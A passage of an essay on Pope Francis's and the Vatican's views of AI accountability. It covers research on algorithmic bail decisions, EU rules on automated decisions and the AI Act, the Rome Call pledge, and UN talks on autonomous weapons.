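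Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They tended to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. In simulations, following the researchers' algorithm could have cut crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while reducing racial disparities. These figures suggest that refusing to use the algorithm also harms people, including some of those in jail.

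Later findings are more mixed. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing the judges' decisions where they made such mistakes improved results, but whether replacing all their decisions would help depended on the goals chosen for the system.

In the Dane County trial, showing judges the tool's recommendation didn't significantly change how often they were right. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the tool, deciding alone, would have demanded unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did, without clearly missing fewer of the people who went on to offend. Whether this makes the tool worse overall depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. For missed court dates, the judges did clearly better if an unnecessary bail order counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release.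 The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool was clearly better. They also had Llama 3, a language model, decide the same cases from the same facts, and it too was harsher than the judges. Llama 3 is an old model now, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

These results don't contradict Kleinberg's. His team built a machine-learning model for the purpose and tested it only in simulation, while the Dane County tool adds up points for a handful of factors. Whether algorithms are better than judges is probably too broad a question to answer, because algorithms differ and so do judges. Victoria Angelova and her colleagues studied 62 judges who could overrule a risk tool, and found that a minority did better than the tool's recommendations. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts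 little. Those who did better were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. So some judges do notice things that aren't in the data, as Francis would hope.

### A right to human judgement

Reid Hoffman told The Atlantic that at one of the Minerva meetings, the group discussed whether AI could eventually be trusted with criminal sentencing. He thought AI might make better judges than humans if someone could fix the technical problems. A Catholic participant then asked, "Don't we as humans have a right to be judged by humans?" Hoffman's recollection is the only account of the exchange, and he didn't name the participant.

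The question remains even if Hoffman's prediction is right. If people have such a right, they have it even when the machine is more accurate, just as a defendant has a right to a trial even when everyone knows the verdict. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago made a related point to the magazine, saying that something is lost when people "reduce ethics and morality to a mathematical equation". But a right of this kind could harm the people it is meant to protect. A black defendant in Virginia might well prefer the algorithm. He should be able to waive the right if it belongs to him, but he can't if it is really a duty of the state, and someone would then have to justify the longer sentence to him.

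The right would also mean little if the human simply signed whatever the machine produced. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice "automation bias", and legal scholars have worried that judges will show it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence of over-reliance in the studies of judges. In Dane County, judges who saw the recommendation went against it about a quarter of the time. In Virginia, the tool's influence shrank over the years. In one laboratory experiment, people who saw algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

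This evidence is only partly reassuring, because almost all of it comes from American courts and a few tools, and judges are unusually independent. Research on automation bias suggests that workload affects how people respond to automated advice, so an official with forty asylum files to clear by Friday may behave quite differently from a judge.

Human judgement can also rest on fewer factors than it appears to. A 1970s study found that judges setting bail claimed to weigh many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a simple rule using two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. A judge who decides this way is already acting much like an algorithm, although the defendant can still argue with the judge in person.

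### What European law requires

The European Union has put a version of this right into law. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

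The word "solely" is important because an organisation could avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the proposal for moving the article away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". National governments' first compromise draft appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament,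 so the existing article applies for now.

The EU's AI Act classes many AI systems as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants, decide who gets public benefits, estimate the risk of reoffending or help authorities examine asylum claims. That covers everything on Francis's December 2023 list. The Act generally allows these systems but requires checks on their data and human overseers who know about automation bias and can overrule them. It bans predictions that a person will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits.

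Most of these high-risk rules aren't in force yet. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and the rules for such uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026.

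EU law is therefore closer to Francis's caution in March 2023 than to his refusal that January. Even after 2027, a government can still use software to help assess an asylum claim, as long as a competent official oversees it and can overrule it. The Act requires that official to have the necessary training and authority, but it does not limit how many files they must process in a day.

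## Who must answer for the technology

When an official uses software to decide an asylum case, many other people have already shaped the decision. Engineers designed the software, a company sold it, a ministry bought it and someone chose the data. Between 2019 and 2023 Pope Francis held nearly all of these people responsible at one time or another, but his trust in them to act well without a law requiring it varied a good deal.

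### Companies and engineers in November 2019

Francis made his strongest demands of technology companies at the November 2019 congress on protecting children online. He told them they were more than mere suppliers of platforms, which is how they had long seen themselves. Reuters reported that he wanted executives and investors held accountable if they put profit before protecting children, for instance by leaving pornography easily accessible.

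A social network suggests contacts, decides what each user sees first and earns more the longer people stay. The companies' view isn't absurd, since nobody blames a telephone company when criminals plan a robbery over its lines, but a telephone company doesn't recommend a stranger to a twelve-year-old, as a social network's software might. Francis seems to have had this sort of difference in mind, because he asked for changes to the products themselves. He backed age checks and "safety by design", which means building protection into a product from the start, and he also wanted legislation.

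Age checks are in some tension with his complaint three months later that a select few know everything about everyone else. To keep children out, a website needs some information about every visitor, including adults. The conflict would be smaller if the site received only confirmation of whether a visitor is old enough, though someone would still have to check the visitor's age.

He also asked computer engineers to feel personally responsible for the future they were building. This makes most sense for decisions that one person controls. An engineer can refuse to release a feature she knows exposes children to strangers, but she can't change how her employer makes money, and the employer can give the job to someone else. Gomes lists scientists, the media, businesses, legislators, parents and religious leaders among the others Francis called on to act. When so many groups share a duty, each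 can easily wait for the others to act.

### Algor-ethics

In the text that Archbishop Paglia read out in February 2020, Francis put less faith in engineers, writing that people can't just rely on the "moral sense" of those who design algorithms. A well-meaning team can build a product whose effects none of them wanted. He also didn't think it would be enough to train people to use the technology correctly, because the tools aren't neutral.

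Francis therefore called for "intermediate social bodies" that could express the ethical sensibilities of users and educators. In Catholic social thought, intermediate bodies are associations that stand between the individual and the state, such as trade unions or parents' groups. He didn't say who should set up the new ones, who would pay for them, or what they could do if a company ignored them.

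The same text contains his fullest account of algor-ethics, a word he had already used in November 2019. He defined it as "the ethical development of algorithms" and described it as a new discipline that was beginning to emerge. Its aim would be "a competent and shared review" of how people bring technology into their dealings with one another. The phrase suggests that the reviewers must understand the technology, but that experts shouldn't do the review alone. Francis hoped algor-ethics would bring four principles of Catholic social teaching into technical work: dignity, justice, solidarity and subsidiarity. Subsidiarity means that a larger body shouldn't take over what a smaller or more local one can do well.

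Algor-ethics differs from both law and professional codes. Suppose a bank is building a model to decide who gets a loan. The law forbids the bank to discriminate, and a court can penalise it afterwards. A professional code, which a profession writes for its own members, tells the engineers to be honest about the model's errors. Neither is likely to settle whether the model should select borrowers who will repay or borrowers who will be profitable. These groups differ because someone who struggles for years and keeps paying late fees can be very profitable. Algor-ethics would put that choice to engineers, borrowers and others before it is made.

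But the bank could take part in the review and still choose profit, and nothing in Francis's definition would stop it. He presumably saw this, because he named law, along with ethics and education, as one of the three coordinates of the pledge that companies signed that day.

In January 2023 Francis defined algor-ethics slightly differently, as "ethical reflection on the use of algorithms". This sounds weaker, since people can reflect on the use of a product long after its makers have sold it. But he still wanted this reflection to influence technical development, and in December he returned to the 2020 definition, so the difference probably comes from drafting.

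### What the Rome Call's signatories agreed to

The pledge was the Rome Call. Its first signatories were Paglia, Brad Smith of Microsoft, John Kelly III of IBM, Qu Dongyu of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Paola Pisano for the Italian government, according to the Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome*. The text of the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) contains six principles:

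- Transparency: AI systems must, in principle, be explainable.
- Inclusion: developers must consider everyone's needs, so that everyone can benefit.
- Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must proceed with responsibility and transparency.
- Impartiality: nobody should create bias or act on it.
- Reliability: AI systems must be able to work reliably.
- Security and privacy: AI systems must work securely and respect users' privacy.

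By signing, the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote algor-ethics as these principles define it, but they commit to little else. The text has no deadlines, reports, audits or penalties, and no procedure for expelling a signatory. The principles are also too general for anyone to show that a product violates them. For example, a company that says its system works reliably can choose its own acceptable error rate.

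The Rome Call for AI Ethics does not rely on a pledge alone. It describes "in some cases, legal regulations" as indispensable, proposes considering a "duty of explanation" to people affected by automated decisions, and encourages new regulation of riskier technologies such as facial recognition. This may be the most useful part of the document, because a critic could quote it back to Microsoft or IBM if either opposed every rule on facial recognition.

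The pledge's website now states the obligation more strongly. In Rome Call's *The call*, a page on the site, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles. The principle of responsibility is now called accountability, on the grounds that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. Transparency now requires systems to be "understandable to all", a standard no large neural network meets, even for the people who train it. Signatories should also expect costs and an industrial commitment in developing and distributing their products, according to another passage on the site, from the Rome Call. A company that took all this seriously would have much to do, but the text it signed names nobody to check its compliance.

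In January 2023 Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah came to the Vatican with the Jewish and Muslim delegations that were joining the Call. The FAO's *AI Ethics* quotes IBM's Darío Gil as saying that reasoning through the ethics of such advances was a task for all of society's institutions, "including religious ones". The new signatories made the Call harder to dismiss as a Catholic concern, though it was no more binding than before.

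### Conscience and law

Two months later, in the Minerva address, Francis relied heavily on the people who build the technology. He said AI would fulfil its potential only with "a constant and consistent commitment" from developers to act ethically and responsibly, and was reassured that many were trying. He was also glad that a consensus had emerged on six values: inclusion, transparency, security, equity, privacy and reliability. Yet he began his next paragraph by saying that reaching a consensus in these areas "will be no easy task". Perhaps he meant that people agree on the words but not yet on how to apply them.

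His list is nearly the same as the Rome Call's, but it separates security from privacy and leaves out responsibility. The omission is probably accidental, given what he had just asked of developers. It still matters, because the other values mostly describe a system and its effects, while responsibility requires a person. A hospital could buy software that was secure, reliable and fair, and still have nobody to answer for a patient the software harmed.

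Francis then asked whether any institution, national or international, can make technology companies answer for "the social and cultural impact of their products", but he didn't answer the question. Holding companies responsible for that impact is much harder than enforcing ordinary product liability. Someone injured because of faulty brakes can sue the car's manufacturer and point to the injury. If an app gradually makes millions of people less patient with one another, it isn't clear who would sue or what a court would measure.

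By December he was more sceptical of good intentions, writing in the peace message that it isn't enough "to presume a commitment" to ethics among those who design algorithms. He wanted new or stronger bodies to examine ethical problems and protect the rights of people who use AI or are affected by it. He wanted "a clear legal responsibility" for producers, deployers and governments when systems manipulate people's choices. He also urged countries to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI.

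Francis cites the Minerva address in a footnote to the sentence about new bodies, but he mentioned no such bodies in that address. The idea is much closer to the intermediate bodies of February 2020, so he was at least partly returning to an older position.

Francis wanted legislation in November 2019 and named law as part of the Rome Call's purpose in 2020. In March 2023 he relied more on developers' goodwill than he had in 2019, so the speeches don't really show a steady move from conscience to law.

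His choice of audience explains some of this, since technologists can change their products but only governments can sign a treaty. His messages to governments did become more definite. In September 2020 he told the United Nations that people are free to limit and direct technology, and that discussions of AI should take this into account. In December 2023 he asked for a treaty. With technology companies he became, if anything, gentler, moving from demands in November 2019 to thanks and encouragement in January and March 2023. There are too few speeches to be confident about either trend, and the 2019 demands concerned the sexual abuse of children, about which anyone would speak more sharply than about AI in general.

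### Pledges, photographs and tools

The obvious criticism of the Rome Call is that a voluntary pledge binds no one. Seven months after the signing, Francis warned the UN, quoting his own 2015 speech, against "declarationist nominalism", meaning declarations that soothe the conscience and change little. He was talking about governments' broken promises on development and climate, but the phrase could apply equally to companies.

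A defender could reply that pledges often come before laws and help to shape them, and that they give employees and journalists a standard to hold a company to. This argument is reasonable, and the drafters' support for regulation supports it, but it would be more convincing with an example of a product that a signatory had changed or abandoned because of the Call.

Another worry is that companies gain more from contact with the Vatican than the Church does. The Atlantic suggests that these talks let technology leaders repair a poor reputation by showing that they take ethics seriously, and calls photographs with Francis "a rite of passage for tech CEOs". A company can use such a photograph whether or not it changes its conduct. Some Catholics have refused to work with the industry. The relationship may also restrain the Church, which could lose access to the companies if it became too critical.

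Cardinal Cupich concedes much of this. He told the magazine there is a "possibility" that the collaboration "could go off the rails and even be manipulated" by companies that put profit first. He still thinks the Church should "stay in the game", get to know people and try to persuade them. Éric Salobir, who helped found the Minerva meetings, thinks trying to stop AI is as useless as trying to stop the rain.

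Salobir's comparison doesn't fit Francis's view of AI. Nobody makes the rain, so nobody has to answer for it, but Francis's central point was that people make AI and choose what it is for. Cupich's answer is better, but it depends on whether persuasion works, and there is some evidence that it does. A priest, a bishop and a theologian, all Catholic, were among the few outside contributors to the document in which Anthropic sets out the values of its model Claude. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance, both of which the Vatican had warned against. The company may well have refused for other reasons, and it gained customers by doing so, but this is still more than a photo opportunity.

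Michael Hanby's objection to calling AI a tool is harder to address with any of these methods. He worries less about an AI catastrophe than about people becoming less human as they hand reflection and companionship over to chatbots. If he is right, products that work as designed and that people use willingly could do a great deal of harm that audits would not find and users would not complain about.

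The word "tool" can mean that a machine can't be held responsible for harm. Francis needed that meaning, because otherwise a company could blame its software. The word can also suggest that technology is neutral, like a hammer, and does good or harm only as its owner chooses. Francis rejected that idea in 2020, but people who hear a pope call AI a tool may well think he means it is neutral.

### What later documents kept

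Francis himself used the word in June 2024, when he spoke to the G7 leaders. He also praised the Rome Call and kept using the term algor-ethics.

The fullest later treatment from his papacy is *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence by the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education. Francis approved it on 14 January 2025, two weeks before its release, according to the US Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*. *Antiqua et Nova* reuses a good deal of the early material. From February 2020 it takes the phrase "epochal change", the claim that technology shapes the world and engages consciences, and the description of human rights as a point of convergence. From the Minerva address it takes dignity as the key criterion for new technologies and the sentence about evidence of growing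 inequality. It uses the December 2023 test of true progress rather than the stricter version from September 2019.

They also say more about responsibility than Francis did. Only a human being is a moral agent, they argue, so it must be possible to identify who answers for an AI system at every stage of its use. They think this is difficult because it is hard to follow how a deep neural network reaches its results, and the effects may appear only years later. They also warn that people may have less control over AI as systems learn more independently.

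The Vatican's account of who is responsible is a little uneven. Responsibility starts with those who develop and manage a system, but those who use it and follow its results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". If a doctor follows a diagnostic program that its maker trained on bad data, "ultimately" seems to place the main burden on the doctor, who had no way of seeing the data. The Vatican also wants regulation to keep every legal entity accountable, so it probably didn't mean to excuse the maker, though a manufacturer's lawyer might argue that the wording does.

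Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025, soon returned to the subject of the 2019 congress. He told a conference on children and AI that protecting minors' dignity "cannot be reduced to policies" and that families and educators need proper formation in digital matters (Catholic Herald, 2025). Francis had put more of the burden on companies, though Leo has also criticised the "oligopolistic control" that a few of them have over AI.

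In May 2026 Leo published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which therefore carries more weight than any of Francis's nine statements. Religion Watch's *Catholicism’s global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges* (2026) describes a symposium at which Joshua Hochschild, a Catholic philosopher, said the encyclical was an attempt to confirm social teaching as part of the Church's mission. Participants also noted that Leo had questioned traditional just war teaching in light of new technology, and they expected this to cause argument inside and outside the Church.

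### Weapons and the UN talks

In September 2020, Pope Francis warned the UN in *Video Message of His Holiness Pope Francis* (2020) that lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision, "irreversibly alter the nature of warfare" and detach it further from human agency. He did not ask for a ban on these weapons, though he was willing to endorse legal bans on others. In the same message, he urged support for the treaties on nuclear disarmament and prohibition.

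In December 2023 Francis wrote that moral judgement is more than a collection of algorithms, and that autonomous weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects". He concluded that it is imperative to ensure "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" of weapons.

People can fairly answer only for what they could foresee or control. A commander who orders a minefield arguably answers for it, even though a landmine isn't a responsible subject, and the same could hold for an autonomous drone. But a commander who releases a drone that chooses among thousands of possible targets over several hours may have no idea whom it will kill. This is presumably why Francis wanted the oversight to be "meaningful".

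He also gives a reason to doubt that human oversight is enough. In the same passage he complains that remote-controlled weapons have already lessened people's sense of the destruction those weapons cause and of their responsibility for it. Those weapons have human operators, and a person who can feel detached from a killing he ordered himself may feel more detached from one he merely approved. Six months later Francis went further, telling the G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life and that countries should ultimately ban weapons that do.

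Governments haven't agreed to that. In November 2026 the parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a review conference. Midway through, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference decides only by consensus, and countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant to accept limits.

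On 21 November the 128 parties agreed to start the "elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the work should establish which weapons international humanitarian law can forbid and which it can only regulate. The parties didn't commit to a binding treaty, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, pointed out that armies are already using AI to help choose targets.
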